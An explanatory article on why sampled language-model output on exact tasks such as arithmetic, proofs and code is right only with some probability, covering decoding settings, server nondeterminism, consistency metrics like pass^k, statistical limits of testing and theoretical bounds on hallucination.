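# How Reliable Sampled Language-Model Output Can Be on Exact Reasoning Tasks, and What Checking Recovers

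## How a language model samples an answer, and what an exact task asks of it

A language model is a neural network that takes the opening of a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. A short program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. Most chat assistants, coding agents and systems that write mathematical proofs work this way.

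Random sampling does little harm in a letter or a summary, because many wordings would work. But a sum, a formal proof or a fully specified program is either right or wrong, and one badly sampled token can make it wrong. A model's answer to such a task is therefore right with some probability. To rely on the output, users need to know where that probability comes from and how much sampling several answers or checking them can raise it.

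### Tokens, scores and probabilities

The pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short strings of digits. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Models split numbers into tokens differently, so the number of draws an arithmetic answer takes also differs. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition errors, notes that Gemma 3 uses one token for each digit, while GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left. In Llama 3, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the model can answer a sum like 412 + 365 in one draw. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that its accuracy on such sums is about 99%.

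At each step the network reads the prompt and everything generated so far and boils it down to a list of numbers, the vector $h$. Training has also left it with a vector $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. The score of that token is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

which tends to come out high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Scores (the field calls them logits) can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

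$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. At $T = 1$ it has no effect. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every wrong token a nonzero probability, however low its score.

The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$,

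$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the tokens drawn before it, including any mistakes. The model cannot erase a token, though it can write a correction later. Whether errors accumulate as answers get longer is a separate question. In their tutorial on this process, *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) count about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000. Plain softmax gives each of them a positive probability.

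### From probabilities to a chosen token

The decoding rule is the procedure that picks a token once the network has computed its scores. The simplest rule draws at the stated odds, so that a token with probability 0.87 comes up 87 times in a hundred. Temperature changes those odds. Suppose the right next digit is 7, and the network gives 7 a score of 4, gives 6 a score of 2 and gives 1 a score of 0. (The scores are invented, and the rest of the vocabulary is left out.)

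| Temperature | 7 (right) | 6 | 1 | Chance of a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 33.5% |

The network produces the same scores in all three rows. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 makes the error about eighteen times rarer, but only because the right digit already had the highest score. If the scores of 7 and 6 were swapped, the same change would reduce the right digit's chance from 24.5% to 1.8%. Temperature changes how strongly sampling favors the tokens with higher scores, but it adds no information about which token is correct.

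As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. The formula is undefined at zero, so software usually treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, although deployed services can still return different outputs at temperature zero. Greedy decoding may also miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching all answers for the most probable one is intractable.

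The effect of temperature on accuracy varies a lot between models. On a test of reasoning about code, *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) reports nearly the same score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under greedy decoding (67.0%) and at temperature 1 (68.0%). But in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), Llama 3.1's accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro fell by 38 points in one run and 45 in another when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. Greedy decoding can also do worse than sampling. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight scored 60.6% under greedy decoding and 65.0% at temperature 0.6. Under greedy decoding, 28.8% of its outputs got stuck in loops, compared with 18.0% with sampling.

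The other common adjustment is truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (this $p$ is a setting, unrelated to the success rate $p$ defined later). They argued that the vocabulary has a long tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together drawn often enough to derail a text. A fixed $k$ cuts off good tokens when many continuations are reasonable and lets in bad ones when only one or two are.

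In the three-digit example at temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 keeps 7 and 6 and drops 1, which lowers the chance of a wrong digit from 13.3% to 11.9%. At 0.8 it keeps only 7, so that chance falls to zero. But if 1 were the right digit, neither setting could produce it, no matter how many times the model sampled.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this trade-off in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. If the network never understates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than $\delta$, then a cutoff at $1 - e^{-\delta}$ or above removes every token whose true probability is zero. With $\delta = 0.1$ the cutoff is about 9.5%, and it also removes any valid token that the network rates below that level. If the network ranks a bad token above a good one, no cutoff can remove the bad one without removing the good one. "True probability" here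 also means how often a token follows in human text, not how likely it is to be correct.

### Exact tasks and the single-sample success rate

In an exact task, each prompt $x$ has a definite set $A(x)$ of correct answers, and every other answer is wrong. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) gives arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification as examples of what he calls fully verifiable tasks. The set $A(x)$ can be very large, since programs with different variable names, or entirely different algorithms, can meet the same specification.

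Even a sum has more than one correct answer when answers are strings of tokens. When the right result was 1234, Bie and colleagues accepted "1234", "1,234" and "The answer is 1234." but rejected "1 234", with a space. They also accepted a reply that gave 1234 as a possibility and 9999 as its final answer, because their rule accepted any reply containing a matching number. Evaluators have to choose which strings belong in $A(x)$, and the measured success rate depends on that choice.

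The single-sample success rate, $p$, is the total probability that falls on the correct set:

$$p = \sum_{y \in A(x)} P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution after applying temperature and truncation, so $p$ depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding rule. A benchmark score averages $p$ over many questions, so it may not show that the model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong.

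When a model that writes one digit per token adds 2,746 + 3,158 = 5,904, it has to write the 5 first, whereas school addition starts from the right. The hundreds column adds up to 9 (7 + 1 and a carried 1), so a mistaken carry there would turn the 5 into a 6. The tens column adds up to exactly 10, so a missed carry there would turn the 9 into an 8. Bie and colleagues call both cases close carries. Close carries and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of the addition errors of Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025.

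Now suppose the model, at temperature 1, gives the right digits probabilities of 0.96, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.998, and then ends the answer with probability 0.999. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance of the string "5904" is

$$0.96 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.998 \times 0.999 \approx 0.900$$

The written form "5,904" is also correct. If the model puts a comma after the 5 with probability 0.03, writes the 9 after it with probability 0.97, and finishes as before, that adds

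$$0.96 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 \times 0.99 \times 0.998 \times 0.999 \approx 0.028$$

and $p$ is about 0.928. One sampled answer in fourteen is wrong, although every digit of "5904" had at least a 95% chance of coming out right.

Under greedy decoding, the same model on the same prompt has $p = 1$, because the correct token is the most probable one at every step. If the correct first digit, 5, instead had probability 0.48 and 6 had probability 0.51, greedy decoding would have $p = 0$, but sampling at temperature 1 would still get the sum right about 46% of the time.

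### When the model writes out its working first

Most current models do not go straight to the answer. They first write intermediate working, often hidden from the user, which according to OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The working is a token sequence like any other, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, and the decoding rule picks its tokens in the same way. The success rate then becomes an average over every working $r$ the model might produce:

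$$p = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{correct answer} \mid x, r)$$

Nobody can compute that sum, so researchers estimate $p$ by asking the same question many times and taking the share of correct answers. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses 1,024 samples per question at each temperature above zero. With that many samples, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point when $p$ is 0.9.

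Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, traced $p$ for individual questions across 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples at each. Their questions covered coding, mathematics and reasoning about what other people believe. At temperature zero, once outside sources of randomness are gone, the model either always solves a question or never does, so $p$ is 1 or 0. Nearly all the curves either started at 1 and fell steadily as the temperature rose, or started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell. Some questions that greedy decoding gets wrong turn out to be easy. Their curves peak at a temperature just above zero, because a little randomness is enough to get the model off its one wrong path. The four models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the shapes may not carry over exactly to the largest systems.

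Users of those systems may not be able to choose the decoding settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and the models' reasoning is always on. The provider sets the decoding rule for such a model, and users have to measure $p$ from its outputs.

### The calculator

A pocket calculator has no success rate in this sense. For each column, addition takes two digits and an incoming carry and produces a digit and an outgoing carry. There are only 200 possible inputs. A procedure that handles all 200 correctly and passes each carry to the next column correctly adds any two numbers that fit in the calculator. This can be proved without testing any long sums.

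Language models from 2025 were far from that. Bie and colleagues gave them 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually computed the sum with a short program. It still made some errors when it failed to call the program or miscopied the result, because both steps also depend on sampled tokens.

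The newest models are far better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave models 220 problems, made up of addition problems of 10 to 1,000 digits and multiplication of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their mistakes were on addition problems of 300 or 1,000 digits.

Mohsenvand's own system solved all 220 problems with a network of only 0.8 billion parameters by copying the calculator's design. A conventional program shows the network three cells of a worksheet at a time, and the network returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. There are 2,446 such views. Mohsenvand proved in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, that if the network is right on every view the program presents, it is right on problems of any length, and then tested the network on all 2,446. The proof assumes that the surrounding program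 lays out the digits correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol has no comparable proof, and its three wrong answers were complete, within the token budget and in the same form as its 217 right ones.

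## Repeatable output, low error rates and guarantees are different things

People call a system "reliable" when it gives the same answer every time, when it is seldom wrong, or when it is guaranteed to be right. A pocket calculator has all three properties for any sum that fits on its display, so using one word for them does no harm. But a language model can give the same wrong answer every time, or answer nearly every question correctly and still get an important one wrong.

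Let $p(x)$ be the success rate on prompt $x$. Output is repeatable if two runs on the same $x$ give the same text, whether or not the text is correct. The error rate is the average of $1 - p(x)$ over the prompts that users send. A guarantee is an upper bound on $1 - p(x)$ that holds for every $x$.

### Why greedy decoding varies on a shared server

On most shared servers, rounding causes greedy decoding to give different text for the same prompt, even though the method involves no random draw.

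Computers store the values in a neural network with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Computing a token's score involves many sums, each with thousands of terms. The server computes them on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores working in parallel, and it usually processes several users' requests together as a batch. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order in which the terms are added, which slightly changes the score.

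Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identified this as the main cause, rather than the usual explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Computing a language model's scores normally involves no step that depends on which core finishes first, and running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives identical results. A server that receives exactly the same batch again will produce the same output, but users cannot arrange that because they do not control how many other people are sending requests.

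A tiny difference in scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after the same text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word in each run, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the text can differ too.

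Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 distinct texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was not an error.

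The fix is to make the computation batch-invariant, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as giving a request the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and where in the batch the request sits. Thinking Machines Lab did this by using the same order of addition for every batch size. For example, if a sum over 1,000 stored entries has to be split, the software always cuts it into three pieces of 256 entries and one of 232, rather than into however many equal pieces would keep the cores busy at that moment. With this fix, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

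The fix also made the server slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS, the group behind the widely used model-serving program SGLang, later reduced the slowdown. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34%, though on different workloads. Requests that don't need repeatable output can also be slowed. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output forced its whole batch through the slower software, and throughput dropped by 56%. *CoRun* instead proposes padding inputs so that the network always receives the same shape, which allows most of the fast software to stay in use.

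Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse results stored from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations they tried matched in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. One test compared the scores the server computed while writing a response with those it computed when reading the same text as a prompt. In one vLLM configuration, the two sets of scores agreed exactly at only 5 of 384 positions. The system that Qin and colleagues built matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They also have a machine-checked proof that it will keep matching, provided that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. They point out that a system can satisfy their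 definition of determinism and still compute the wrong scores for its model.

### How much accuracy varies

The most quoted figure comes from Yuan and colleagues, who report that accuracy under greedy decoding varied by up to 9%. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The 9% is the standard deviation across those combinations for one of the models on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was about one percentage point, even though its output text differed between combinations on more than 90% of the problems.

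Those results used a 16-bit number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the order of addition can still change the result, but the rounding differences are so small that they rarely change which token scores highest. The standard deviation on the 30 problems fell to zero, and only 2.2% of the 500 problems produced differing texts. Yuan and colleagues estimate that full 32-bit computation doubles memory use and running time. They suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each use, which needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit computation.

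Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities while varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. So $p(x)$ depends slightly on how busy the server is.

Sampling can still be made repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed, a number it uses to generate a noise value for each candidate token. It adds each noise value to that token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise distribution is chosen so that this is equivalent to drawing a token at the softmax probabilities. The same prompt and seed then give the same text at any temperature. Hydari and Iqbal note that, more generally, a sampled answer is a deterministic function of its inputs once the seed and the computing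 conditions are fixed. They add that fixing the seed doesn't prevent a web page or database from changing between two runs of an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools.

### The case against enforced determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that making language models deterministic does harm, and they single out the Thinking Machines work. They write that a model defines a distribution of answers, and that a single fixed answer hides most of it. In their view, tests based on one fixed output would reward memorizing the benchmark. Greedy decoding would hide abilities that appear when a model samples several solutions, and would reduce many possible lines of reasoning to a single brittle one. Safety tests would miss rare dangerous outputs.

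The experiment on the claim about benchmarks tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks, using the original questions and reworded versions. Each model's score was its accuracy on the reworded questions divided by its accuracy on the originals. For Claude this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with sampling. But the greedy figures come from one answer per question, while the sampling figures come from a majority vote over ten answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sampling from the effect of voting.

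A more basic problem is that Joshi and colleagues conflate deterministic inference with greedy decoding. Someone who wants ten different solutions can run SGLang with ten seeds. The same seeds will give the same ten solutions the next day, and a majority vote over them will have the same result. This keeps all the diversity that the paper defends and removes only the rounding noise caused by other people's requests, which has nothing to do with the question.

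The paper is right that one greedy run is a poor test of a model. Orly and colleagues found that greedy decoding gets some questions wrong that the same model usually gets right with a little randomness. And if a model produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Joshi and colleagues also warn that if output is deterministic, an attack that works once works every time. A service can avoid this by using a new seed for every request, and if it records each seed, its engineers can still replay what happened.

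They accept that determinism is useful for debugging, for checking that an update has not broken anything and for some kinds of training. LMSYS likewise recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The remaining dispute is over whether repeatability should be the default, which depends mostly on whether it is worth the slowdown.

### Randomness is not the fault

The model in the earlier example slightly prefers 6 to the correct 5 as the first digit of 2,746 + 3,158. If a user asks it for the sum 1,000 times with greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, it will give the same wrong answer every time. With sampling, it would sometimes give the right answer.

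The Miller–Rabin test is a random procedure that people trust with their encryption keys, which depend on large prime numbers. To test an odd number $n$, write $n - 1 = 2^s d$ with $d$ odd. Then draw a random whole number $a$ from 1 to $n-1$ and compute

$$a^d,\; a^{2d},\; a^{4d},\; \dots,\; a^{2^{s-1}d}$$

keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. Each term is the square of the one before, and squaring the last one would give $a^{n-1}$. If $n$ is prime, $a^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1, by a theorem of Fermat's. For a prime $n$, the only remainders whose square is 1 are 1 and $n-1$. Working backwards from the end, either some term in the list is $n-1$ or all of them are 1. If neither is the case, $n$ is certainly not prime.

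For $n = 25$, $n - 1$ is $2^3 \times 3$. The draw $a = 2$ gives 8, 14 and 21, which proves that 25 is not prime. The draw $a = 7$ gives 18 and then 24, so 25 passes as if it were prime. Four of the 24 possible draws (1, 7, 18 and 24) are misleading. In 1980 Michael Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the draws are misleading for any odd composite number. The chance that 20 independent draws are all misleading is therefore at most $4^{-20}$, less than one in a trillion.

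That probability is over the test's own random draws, not over the numbers people test, so it holds for each number separately, even one chosen to make the test fail. A language model's samples can also be independent draws, but nobody has proved a limit on $1 - p(x)$ that holds for every prompt. When $p(x)$ is close to zero, 20 more samples will probably all be wrong.

Making Miller–Rabin repeatable can remove its guarantee. If a program always uses the same values for $a$, an attacker can look for a composite number that passes the test for all of them. In 1995 François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes for every prime value of $a$ below 307.

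### How often every run succeeds

To separate models that always fail on the same tasks from models that fail now and then on all of them, *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the probability that $k$ independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks } x \text{ of } p(x)^k$$

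Coverage, by contrast, requires only one success among the runs. To estimate pass^k, the benchmark runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. The estimate for each task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

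Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on every task, and another is always right on 90% of the tasks and always wrong on the rest. Both score 90% in a single run, but the first model's pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or about 43%, and the second's is 90%. For any model that averages 90%, pass^8 lies between these two values and rises as failures concentrate on particular tasks. The second model is easier to work with once users know which tasks it can do, because they don't need to supervise it on those.

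Real agents fall between the extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single runs on the retail tasks of τ-bench and completed 25% of the tasks in all eight runs. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them in all eight. So GPT-4o could do some tasks nearly every time and many others only sometimes. These calculations assume independent runs, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that runs are often not independent in practice.

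Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent figures in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
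|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra passed nearly twice as many tasks every time. It also failed more than three times as many tasks every time. Which of them is better depends on whether somebody will be checking the results. (Li and colleagues also report pass^20, but they estimate it by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with one failure in 20 runs then still counts as 36% of a success, so the counts are the better guide.)

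Some of this variation comes from outside the agents. Another language model played the customer, and two AI judges flagged unsupported statements in 10.4% of its follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed far fewer of these flags than of the judges' favorable labels, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The benchmark also counts technical faults as failures.

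Smaller studies find the same pattern. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them succeeded in all five. On another set of 50 tasks, the share whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% for a GPT Sol agent to 46% for a Claude Sonnet agent.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They measured consistency on each task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs. This is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so it measures whether outcomes repeat, not whether they are correct. Accuracy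 rose over that period while consistency remained low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Accuracy and consistency do not always diverge like this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the most accurate agent over five runs was also the most consistent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers and where the average success rate was 93%. The two measures have to converge as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 of at least 92%. The gap that Rabanser and colleagues found will probably narrow on any benchmark that models come close to solving.

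### What a clean test record proves

A model that has never failed in testing may still have a positive error rate. If the true error rate is $q$ and the test questions are independent random draws, the chance of no errors in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a thousand trials, this limit is about 0.3%.

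For small $n$, it is better to solve $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ exactly. For a single task in the study by Li and colleagues, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The rule also shows how far testing falls short of safety engineering standards. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous operation. Mohsenvand's small arithmetic network solved all 220 of its test problems. If those problems had been drawn at random from the ones users pose, the results alone would put an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. A separate proof that the network works on problems of any length is a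 much stronger result.

### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction attaches a stated level of confidence to the output of any model, however bad, by returning a set of answers instead of one. For 90% confidence, a user might collect 99 questions with known answers and choose a score for how odd an answer looks, such as the share of the model's samples that disagree with it. The user then scores the correct answer to each question and takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new question, the method returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

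If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct answer. This holds regardless of the model's quality.

A weak model needs large sets to meet the guarantee, and large sets are of little use when the task needs one exact answer. If the correct answer never appears in the model's samples, the method may have to return a set that allows any answer. The score used to build the sets must also help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On CORE-Bench, the agents reported an average confidence of only 32%, and none appeared to separate its correct results from its incorrect ones better than random guessing. Sets built from such confidence scores would still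 be valid, but they would be nearly useless.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over questions, so it does not protect someone with a hard question. A method would meet it exactly if its sets always contained the correct answer for the easiest nine tenths of questions and never for the hardest tenth.

### When the inputs change, or an adversary picks them

Let $D(x)$ be the share of prompts that are $x$. The average-case error and the worst-case error are

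$$\sum_x D(x)\,\bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x \bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)$$

The rule of three bounds the average error rate for the distribution $D$ that supplied the test questions, and conformal prediction's guarantee holds for the $D$ that supplied its 99 examples. If $D$ changes, neither is guaranteed to hold, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a model makes no errors on short sums but gets 10% of 300-digit sums wrong, and one sum in 1,000 is that long. Its average error rate is 0.01%. A test of 3,000 random sums has a 74% chance of finding no errors, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%, and the average error rate is indeed below that. But if a programmer uses the model in software that adds only 300-digit numbers, the error rate is 10%, a hundred times that limit. Statisticians can correct for such a shift if they know how the frequency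 of each kind of input has changed, but users of a general-purpose model seldom know this.

Even a slight change in the prompts can lower the success rate, as it did for many models when Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions without changing their meaning. They did not test deliberate attacks, which are harder to guard against because an attacker does not draw prompts from $D$ and can try a million of them to find one that fails. A model with an error rate of one in a million could still fail every time on any given prompt that makes up less than a millionth of the traffic, and almost every long prompt is rarer than that. Against an attacker, a user needs a proof that covers every input, as with the calculator and Miller–Rabin, or a checker that never accepts a wrong answer.

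## Why a learned distribution gives probability to wrong answers

A wrong answer can come from the random draw or from the scores the model gives to tokens, and Mohsenvand's small arithmetic network shows both. Before its arithmetic training, the network ranked the correct tokens first on only 12 of its 2,446 worksheet views, so greedy decoding would have failed on nearly all of them. After training, it ranks the correct tokens first on every view, and greedy decoding gets them all right. But when the network adds 5 and 6 with no carry coming in, a correct token scores only 3.02 points higher than the closest wrong one. Sampling at temperature 1 would get that step wrong at least 4.6% of the time.

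Softmax alone doesn't explain why errors are this common. Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which gives every string a positive probability must sometimes produce a false one, but such errors could be extremely rare. If the right token's logit were 30 higher than each of 100,000 others, the chance of sampling any wrong token would be less than one in 100 million. It is harder to explain why training leaves wrong answers with a substantial probability, or even ranks one of them first.

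### From writing valid text to recognizing it

In pretraining, a network learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which developers train further to make an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They turn the base model into a classifier that sorts texts into valid and invalid, and prove that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

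Suppose every plausible text belongs either to a set $V$ of valid texts or to a set $E$ of errors. The training texts follow a distribution $p$ that contains only valid texts, and the base model has learned its own distribution $\hat p$. Now toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from $p$. On tails, pick a member of $E$, each with the same chance. The classifier has to say whether the text is valid, and it accepts a text $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. If it is wrong with probability $c$, then

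$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the base model generates an error. The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of texts that the classifier accepts.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. On tails, it may accept an error. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so its total probability of generating accepted errors is at least the classifier's probability of accepting an error on tails. On heads, the classifier may reject a valid text, which happens with probability $1 - p(A)$. The model's probability of generating a rejected text is within $\delta$ of $1 - p(A)$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this probability, because there are at most $|V|$ rejected valid texts and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest is the probability of generating a rejected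 error. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because heads and tails each come up half the time.

The term $\delta$ measures calibration, as the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

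Suppose users ask equally often for the birthdays of 100 people. The model has learned 80 of them, and for the other 20 it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each question has one valid answer and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The classifier accepts the 80 learned birthdays. It rejects every date for the other 20 people, including their correct birthdays, because 1/365 is just below the threshold. Those 20 mistakes make $c$ 10%. The accepted answers have 80% of the probability in both distributions, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $20\% - 1/364$, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

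No rule predicts a birthday, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has missed with Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of training examples that appear exactly once to approximate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, minus correction terms of about 12 percentage points with a million training examples or one point with a billion.

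A sum follows a rule, so a model need not have seen it before to answer it correctly. Errors on sums belong to another of the paper's categories, "poor models", meaning models that either cannot represent the rule or have not fitted it well. The paper's example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of". It must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong at least half the time.

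The bound can be very weak for arithmetic, depending on which errors count as plausible. Suppose a model computes four of the six digits of 592 × 392 = 232,064 correctly and guesses the other two, so it is wrong 99% of the time. If $E$ contains all 899,999 other six-digit numbers, the classifier correctly rejects all but 99 of them, and the bound is about 0.01%. If $E$ contains only the 99 wrong numbers to which the model gives probability, the bound is 99%. The argument is strong only for near misses that the model cannot distinguish from the right answer.

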